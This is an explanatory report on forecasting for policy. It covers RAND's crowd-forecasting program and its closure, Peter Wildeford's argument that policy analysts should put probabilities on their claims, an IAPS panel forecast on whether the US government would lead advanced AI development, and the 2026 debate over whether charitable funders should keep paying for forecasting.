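AI Futures Project instead forecast when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use, making 7-nanometer chips with DUV and 5-nanometer chips with EUV. It took its base rates from ASML's history in two ways. The first matched China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and added the years ASML then needed to reach commercial production. China's 2025 DUV prototype resembles ASML's machines of about 2007, when commercial 7-nanometer production was eight to 11 years away. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The second method counted from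 the start of each industry's efforts.

| Milestone | Matching the latest prototype | Counting from the industry's start |
|---|---|---|
| DUV, 7-nanometer chips | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| EUV, 5-nanometer chips | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

This base rate comes from a sample of one company. China might be faster because it knows which approach worked, has stolen trade secrets and hired ASML's engineers, and has far more state money. It might be slower because its suppliers are weaker and its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them.

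News of mass production came a month later. The forecast could still be right because, according to a summary on Slashdot, the new machines still contain some Japanese parts, trail ASML's in performance and could take many months to qualify for production lines. China could begin making DUV machines in 2026 and still not use them for 7-nanometer chips at scale until 2035. The date of use at scale is what matters for policy, and an official who read only the headline of the forecast question or the news story could easily get it wrong by nine years.

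### The end of the program

In May 2025, when RAND published a brochure about the initiative, it still aimed to lead the world in crowd forecasting on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The site had a 2026 season but was gone by August 2026. RAND gave no date or reason in its closing notice.

Over seven seasons, forecasters on the three sites made about 59 forecasts each and wrote a total of 183,752 rationales. The archive contains the leaderboards and the history of the crowd forecast on each scored question. RAND does not list the rationales among the material it preserved, which is unfortunate because they explained the forecasts to officials.

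Critics had questioned the program's value well before it closed. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, one commenter called INFER and Metaculus "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar" and doubted that private influence on decision-makers made up for this, though they allowed that it might. Another asked who read INFER's reports, and whether its staff had regular contact with senior officials and understood the options those officials were choosing between. A third argued that forecasting for governments should usually be private and boring, and more like an advanced Delphi process than a public game.

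Adam Siegel, the head of Cultivate Labs, defended the spending in 2026 in reply to a broader attack, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He argued that $8 million does not go far in Washington. Getting a meeting with someone who controls a budget can require hiring former senior officials to make introductions. If the agency then says yes, contracting takes months and is sometimes impossible because the available contracts don't fit.

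Siegel also argued that accuracy was never the obstacle. By Siegel's count, Cultivate and its predecessor had worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. Those that canceled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, and none did so because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was bad. Acting on an unwelcome forecast would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

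Siegel sells forecasting software, and this account blames the customers. Nobody outside the company can check it, and departing clients don't always give their real reasons. Still, it fits what Samotin and colleagues heard about the intelligence agencies, where people had years of crowd forecasts available but hardly cited them. The reply defends Cultivate better than it defends the grant, because if leaders ignore accurate forecasts, a funder who wants to change policy gets little from paying for more. Siegel more or less accepts this, and wants funders to study how organizations come to use forecasts rather than to build more platforms. Siegel also concedes that the critics are mostly right that nobody can point to decisions the forecasts demonstrably improved.

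### What has replaced it

Cultivate now includes live forecasts in a larger analysis of a few plausible futures and the factors that distinguish them. Siegel thinks senior people reason this way, and that a probability like 63% on a narrow question means little to them on its own.

RAND's forecasting team, working with Metaculus, reached a similar position. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method in which analysts write scenarios, break them into drivers and signals, and choose the forecast questions whose answers would be most informative. They then use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and brief policymakers in time for their planning cycles. The method is close to what CSET attempted in 2020, but gives more attention to briefing policymakers. It also has the same difficulty CSET ran into, which is that a signal can move as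 predicted even though the scenario it is supposed to indicate doesn't happen.

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, written for RAND. They want intelligence analysts to add probabilities and well-specified questions to methods they already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which analysts argue from an adversary's side. Analysts may accept this more readily than a separate website whose forecasts compete with theirs.

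The most ambitious plan is *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written for the administration that took office in January 2025. It proposes a new crowd-forecasting program under the Director of National Intelligence, with a pilot run by either the nonprofit MITRE or the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The memo attributes much of the failure of earlier attempts to internal politics, so it recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions and receive the results in their regular briefings. It also calls for a formal review of how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. INFER and RAND never published such a review, and without one a new program could run for another six years and still not show whether forecasts improve decisions.

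## 2022–2026: Peter Wildeford's case for forecasting by policy analysts, and the case against

INFER and RAND collected forecasts from volunteers and then tried to get officials to read them. The analysts who write policy advice could instead put probabilities on their own claims. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy in Washington and forecasts competitively, has argued for something close to this since 2022.

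### Wildeford's record

Wildeford worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer, then became co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research organization. He also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, where he moved from chief advisory executive to chief strategy officer, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. By April 2026 he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026). The network is an advocacy group that wants the United States to prepare for superintelligence.

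Wildeford placed 20th, 12th, 12th and 1st in four forecasting contests run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 14th of 421 in AI Digest's survey of predictions about AI in 2025. He ranked 40th on Metaculus when he recorded Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter (with Peter Wildeford)* (2022), and has since reached the top 20, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, a page for research fellowship applicants. Winning one contest takes luck as well as skill, but luck alone is unlikely to explain four high finishes. Wildeford has a stake in the subject, since he was on Metaculus's board when he made much of his argument in a 2025 interview.

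### The argument

Wildeford starts by observing that policymakers forecast all the time without saying so. Anyone who backs a policy expects that it will achieve its aim, agencies will be able to enforce it, and new technology won't soon make it obsolete. Writing these expectations down as probabilities makes existing guesses explicit rather than adding new ones.

The usual alternative to numbers is words such as "may" and "could", which people interpret differently. Wildeford gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. They meant that it was more likely to fail than succeed, but Kennedy thought they were more hopeful. A number would have prevented that misunderstanding, though we can't know whether Kennedy would have called off the invasion.

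Numerical forecasts can also be scored. On Clearer Thinking, Wildeford asked whether you would trust a Harvard graduate whose last five statements were all wrong more than someone without a degree whose last five predictions all came true. He would give people with good records more say on politics and world events, and people with prestigious jobs less. The principle is sound, but five predictions are far too few to judge a record. Someone guessing on even-odds questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five right, so about three in a hundred pundits would have perfect records by guessing.

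Finally, Wildeford thinks people can learn forecasting much as they learn a sport, by practicing often and then reviewing what went wrong.

Wildeford says some forecasting training would be "pretty beneficial" for people making high-stakes decisions that depend on what will happen, but he doesn't say that every analyst needs it. His own hiring suggests he ranks forecasting below other skills. On the MATS page, he asks for fellows who can write memos for busy people, know the AI policy landscape and can work independently, but he doesn't ask for a forecasting record. The work itself does include forecasting. In one suggested project, the president has called an emergency meeting about superintelligence, and the fellow must answer questions such as how far ahead China is, with an explicit confidence level for each answer.

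Wildeford's two examples of serious failures show a need for different skills. He describes the Iraq War as a case of asking the right question, whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but being far too confident of the answer. Practice with scored questions should help reduce such overconfidence. Before September 11, he says, the government failed to ask how likely a large attack by hijacked aircraft was, and agencies didn't share what they knew. A forecasting site gives people little practice at spotting such questions, because someone else writes the questions for them.

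### The panel method and a "Manhattan Project" for AI

For forecasts where accuracy matters most, Wildeford recruits a small panel of forecasters and experts in the subject. It works in four steps:

1. Each person makes a forecast alone.
2. The group compares the forecasts and discusses the reasons for them.
3. Each person revises their forecast alone.
4. The organizer takes a weighted average.

IAPS used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") to ask whether the US government would build advanced AI itself, as it built the atomic bomb. The protocol is related to the Delphi method, which RAND used for Chinese lithography, and does not push the group toward a consensus. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes the three-hour online workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part,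 including people who had worked at the CIA, the Pentagon and a national laboratory. Wildeford introduced forecasting and trained the participants in calibration.

The question defined "advanced AI" as a system that makes research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, one could test this by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. In practice, a panel of experts would probably have to decide. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model, so a law forcing a company to hand over a copy afterwards would not count.

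Participants had to assume that someone first builds such a system in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the one to do it. They divided this among five forms of project:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government lab | 4% |
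| Company nationalized partway through | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

The main argument for a government project was competition with China. But four participants thought the government would rather let companies lead, four thought the technology might arrive before the government could organize a project, and three thought the government would more likely acquire a system after a company had built it.

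Before making their final forecasts, the participants saw base rates from 35 past American technologies. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific ones, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies, and 23% of past AI breakthroughs. A statistical tool that treated all five groups as equally informative gave an estimate of 59%. Eight of the 11 participants said the data had raised their forecasts, but the final average was still closer to the 23% for past AI breakthroughs than to the tool's 59%.

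The meeting didn't change people's forecasts much. Their first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. That figure would be the same if everyone had gone up by 20 points, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney also report that the revisions were fairly small on average. So most of whatever the panel gained over a single adviser probably came from averaging, which doesn't require a meeting. The discussion did produce a list of reasons, which may be more useful to a policymaker than a small change in the number.

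The workshop used a plain average instead of the weighted one Wildeford describes, and this made little difference. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. Counting each forecaster twice would give

(12 × 28% + 5 × 40%) / 17 ≈ 32%

which is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

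Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that policy researchers should prepare for both a government project and a private one. They would presumably have concluded the same from a forecast of 20% or 55%, but a forecast of 3% would have been a reason to stop planning for a government project. The exact number therefore mattered less than its being far from both 0% and 100%. The forecast was still useful because others had made much more confident claims. One prominent essay had predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028.

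Forecasters on a Metaculus question cited by Anderson-Samways and Delaney put the chance that "transformative AI" would come from a government project at 13%. On another Metaculus question, 91 forecasters gave a median launch date of February 2028 for a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project. These forecasts are compatible because the government could launch a project in 2028 and a company could still develop transformative AI first.

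*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also took up the workshop's question and its tenfold threshold. The article is evidence that the workshop drew attention, which is easier than influencing a decision.

### Generalists against experts

Wildeford thinks practiced forecasters can beat experts even in fields that are new to the forecasters. He says experts know what matters but have little practice turning what they know into a number. In 2022 he told Clearer Thinking that amateurs using forecasting techniques seemed to be outperforming the experts on COVID, though he gave no scores.

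The evidence for this is more limited than its reputation suggests. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed it for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found few direct comparisons. The best-known one, which is still disputed, compared the Good Judgment Project with US intelligence analysts. A prediction market made up of the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts' own market.

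In Wildeford's panel method, the experts break the question into reasons for and against, and the forecasters judge what number those reasons imply, so the method doesn't depend on generalists being better. The division of labor is sensible, but the IAPS workshop isn't evidence of whether it works, because the question has no outcome yet. It may never have one, since it lapses if nobody in the United States builds such a system by 2035.

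On some questions, it makes little difference whom you ask. For a paper published in March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (co-founded by Tetlock) and its academic partners surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%.

### Forecasting AI itself

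AI is the subject Wildeford most wants the government to forecast, but good forecasters have done poorly on it. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the AI Digest survey and also found that most participants had underestimated progress.

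Here, knowing the subject helped more than being a good general forecaster, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Wildeford's view of generalists. Superforecasters were identified by their results on short-range geopolitical questions, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. That habit may have hurt their accuracy when progress sped up. But the number of questions makes the result look more decisive than it is, because the same fast progress determined the answers to many of them. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have scored well on nearly all of those, with or without good reasons.

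The same caution applies to Wildeford's 14th place. He did better than about 97% of participants, but nearly all of them forecast too low, so he could have ranked that high without his forecasts being close to right.

Wildeford's own predictions in the 2025 interview were cautious. He declined to give a single story about the next few years, and compared himself to a weather forecaster describing a range of possibilities. He said in advance what would change his mind, which is good practice. If AI agents became good at everyday tasks by the end of 2025, he would expect rapid change over the next few years. If they were still poor, the effects on jobs might take decades. But he called the first outcome "plausible", the kind of language he warns policymakers about, and gave no probability.

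### When AI systems can forecast

In 2021 Wildeford wrote a Metaculus question on when an AI program would beat humans at forecasting on the site. By the 2025 interview, the crowd's median forecast was 2031, and he agreed with it. He already used AI to gather and summarize the evidence on a question. He thought AI was good at repeating what was in the news, but not yet as good as he was at noticing what conventional opinion had missed, which was how he made his best forecasts.

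The date now looks too late. In a Metaculus contest covering the last quarter of 2024, professional forecasters beat the best team of bots, but by too little to rule out chance. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, still argued in July 2025 that language models couldn't forecast. That November he interviewed Toby Shevlane, whose company Mantic builds AI forecasters. Shevlane expected that within a few months it would no longer be clear that such systems were worse than human professionals. Shevlane has a product to promote, but the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark also showed AI catching up in 2026. If that trend continued, AI would match the best human forecasters in about a year.

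If this happens, an analyst will gain little from years of practice at choosing between 60% and 70%. Somebody will still have to notice that a question needs asking, as nobody did clearly enough before September 11, and define it so that the answer bears on a decision. The IAPS team went through several rounds of feedback on definitions before anyone made a forecast. Analysts will also have to know when to distrust a forecast, which is hard for someone whose own forecasts have never been scored. So a modest amount of practice may stay useful for longer than the extra skill needed to rank near the top of a leaderboard.

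AI would also remove some practical obstacles. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Officials could ask an AI system their exact question and give it confidential documents that can't be shared with a public crowd.

### The dispute over funding

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that charitable funders should stop paying for forecasting. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year, and had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. A forecaster with that record stood to gain status if others thought forecasting was useful.

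Abramovitch estimated that donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and that the community had put in thousands of person-years. Abramovitch could point to results for other causes, such as hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but saw no comparable list of decisions that forecasting had clearly improved. Abramovitch argued that funders had started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve, and that they kept paying because forecasting is fun and had become part of the community's culture. In Abramovitch's view, people who move a market from 57% to 53% feel that they are improving the world's knowledge, but what they are doing may be closer to playing a board game.

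Abramovitch also noted that funders had mostly paid for platforms and tools. If forecasts were valuable, the argument went, funders would mostly be buying answers to important questions, either from teams of forecasters or by subsidizing markets.

Rosenberg shared many of these concerns, but said that forecasting research had informed important decisions. The institute had worked with AI companies on the policies that govern when they may build more capable models, and had advised senior US national security officials. Most details were confidential, but the clearest public example came from a tournament on existential risk. Forecasters there predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, but thought that progress on those benchmarks did little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg said this had partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals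 for better benchmarks, and that its announcement cited the tournament.

That is a real but small case of a forecast affecting a decision. The decision-maker was a charitable funder that already believed in forecasting and had commissioned work from the institute. The case also shows only that the forecast had an influence, not that the influence was good. One commenter pointed out that superforecasters in the same tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which the commenter thought absurdly low. If AI companies relaxed their safeguards because of such a number and it was wrong, the forecast would have done harm. The confidential cases may be stronger, but the only outsiders who can judge them are funders who have seen the details.

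Rosenberg also argued that it was fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks and organizations that publish data, whose effects are equally hard to trace. This is a good reply to the demand for results like those of a malaria charity, but it doesn't show that forecasting is a better use of money than other policy research. Rosenberg also admitted uncertainty about whether the work would have enough impact in future.

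Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, although it says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its AI fund. One commenter on the forum put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice, so the closure doesn't necessarily mean that it agrees with Abramovitch. It was still inviting proposals to improve forecasting with AI in December 2025. But forecasting projects may now have to compete directly for funding with other ways of reducing the risks from AI, and a popular platform with no clear user would probably do badly.

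### Paying for platforms and learning the skill

Abramovitch's argument is strongest against platforms and has much less bearing on whether an analyst should learn to forecast, which takes far fewer resources. The IAPS workshop took 33 hours of participants' time, plus preparation, and an analyst can add a probability to a memo in minutes. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on greater accuracy, because a reader can't mistake "30%" for "probably".

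An analyst who forecasts also avoids the problem that Siegel described at Cultivate Labs, where clients paid for forecasts and then ignored them. The analyst is already writing something that a decision-maker has asked for. This is the best reason to prefer Wildeford's approach to another public forecasting website, but it rests on a guess about how offices work. The evidence that training improves forecasts comes from tournaments and doesn't show that trained analysts give better advice.

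A scored platform also discourages exaggeration, because forecasters lose points for it. Elsewhere, an analyst who wants a policy adopted can write 40% when they believe 20%, and usually nobody will check. This matters for an advocacy group such as the AI Policy Network, whose job is to persuade. A public record of scored forecasts would help readers decide whether to trust such an analyst's numbers, and keeping one requires a site with suitable questions.

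Commercial prediction markets can't easily fill that role. They have billions of dollars in funding, but much of their trading is on sports and short-term prices, and they are poorly suited to slower policy questions. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens within ten years costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. The expected profit is 20%, or only about 1.8% a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay. Wildeford told Clearer Thinking that for this reason such markets were useful only one or two years ahead. Rosenberg adds that they are bad at estimating a policy's effects, which are often what officials most want to know. Somebody other than traders will have to pay for questions like these if analysts are to practice on them.
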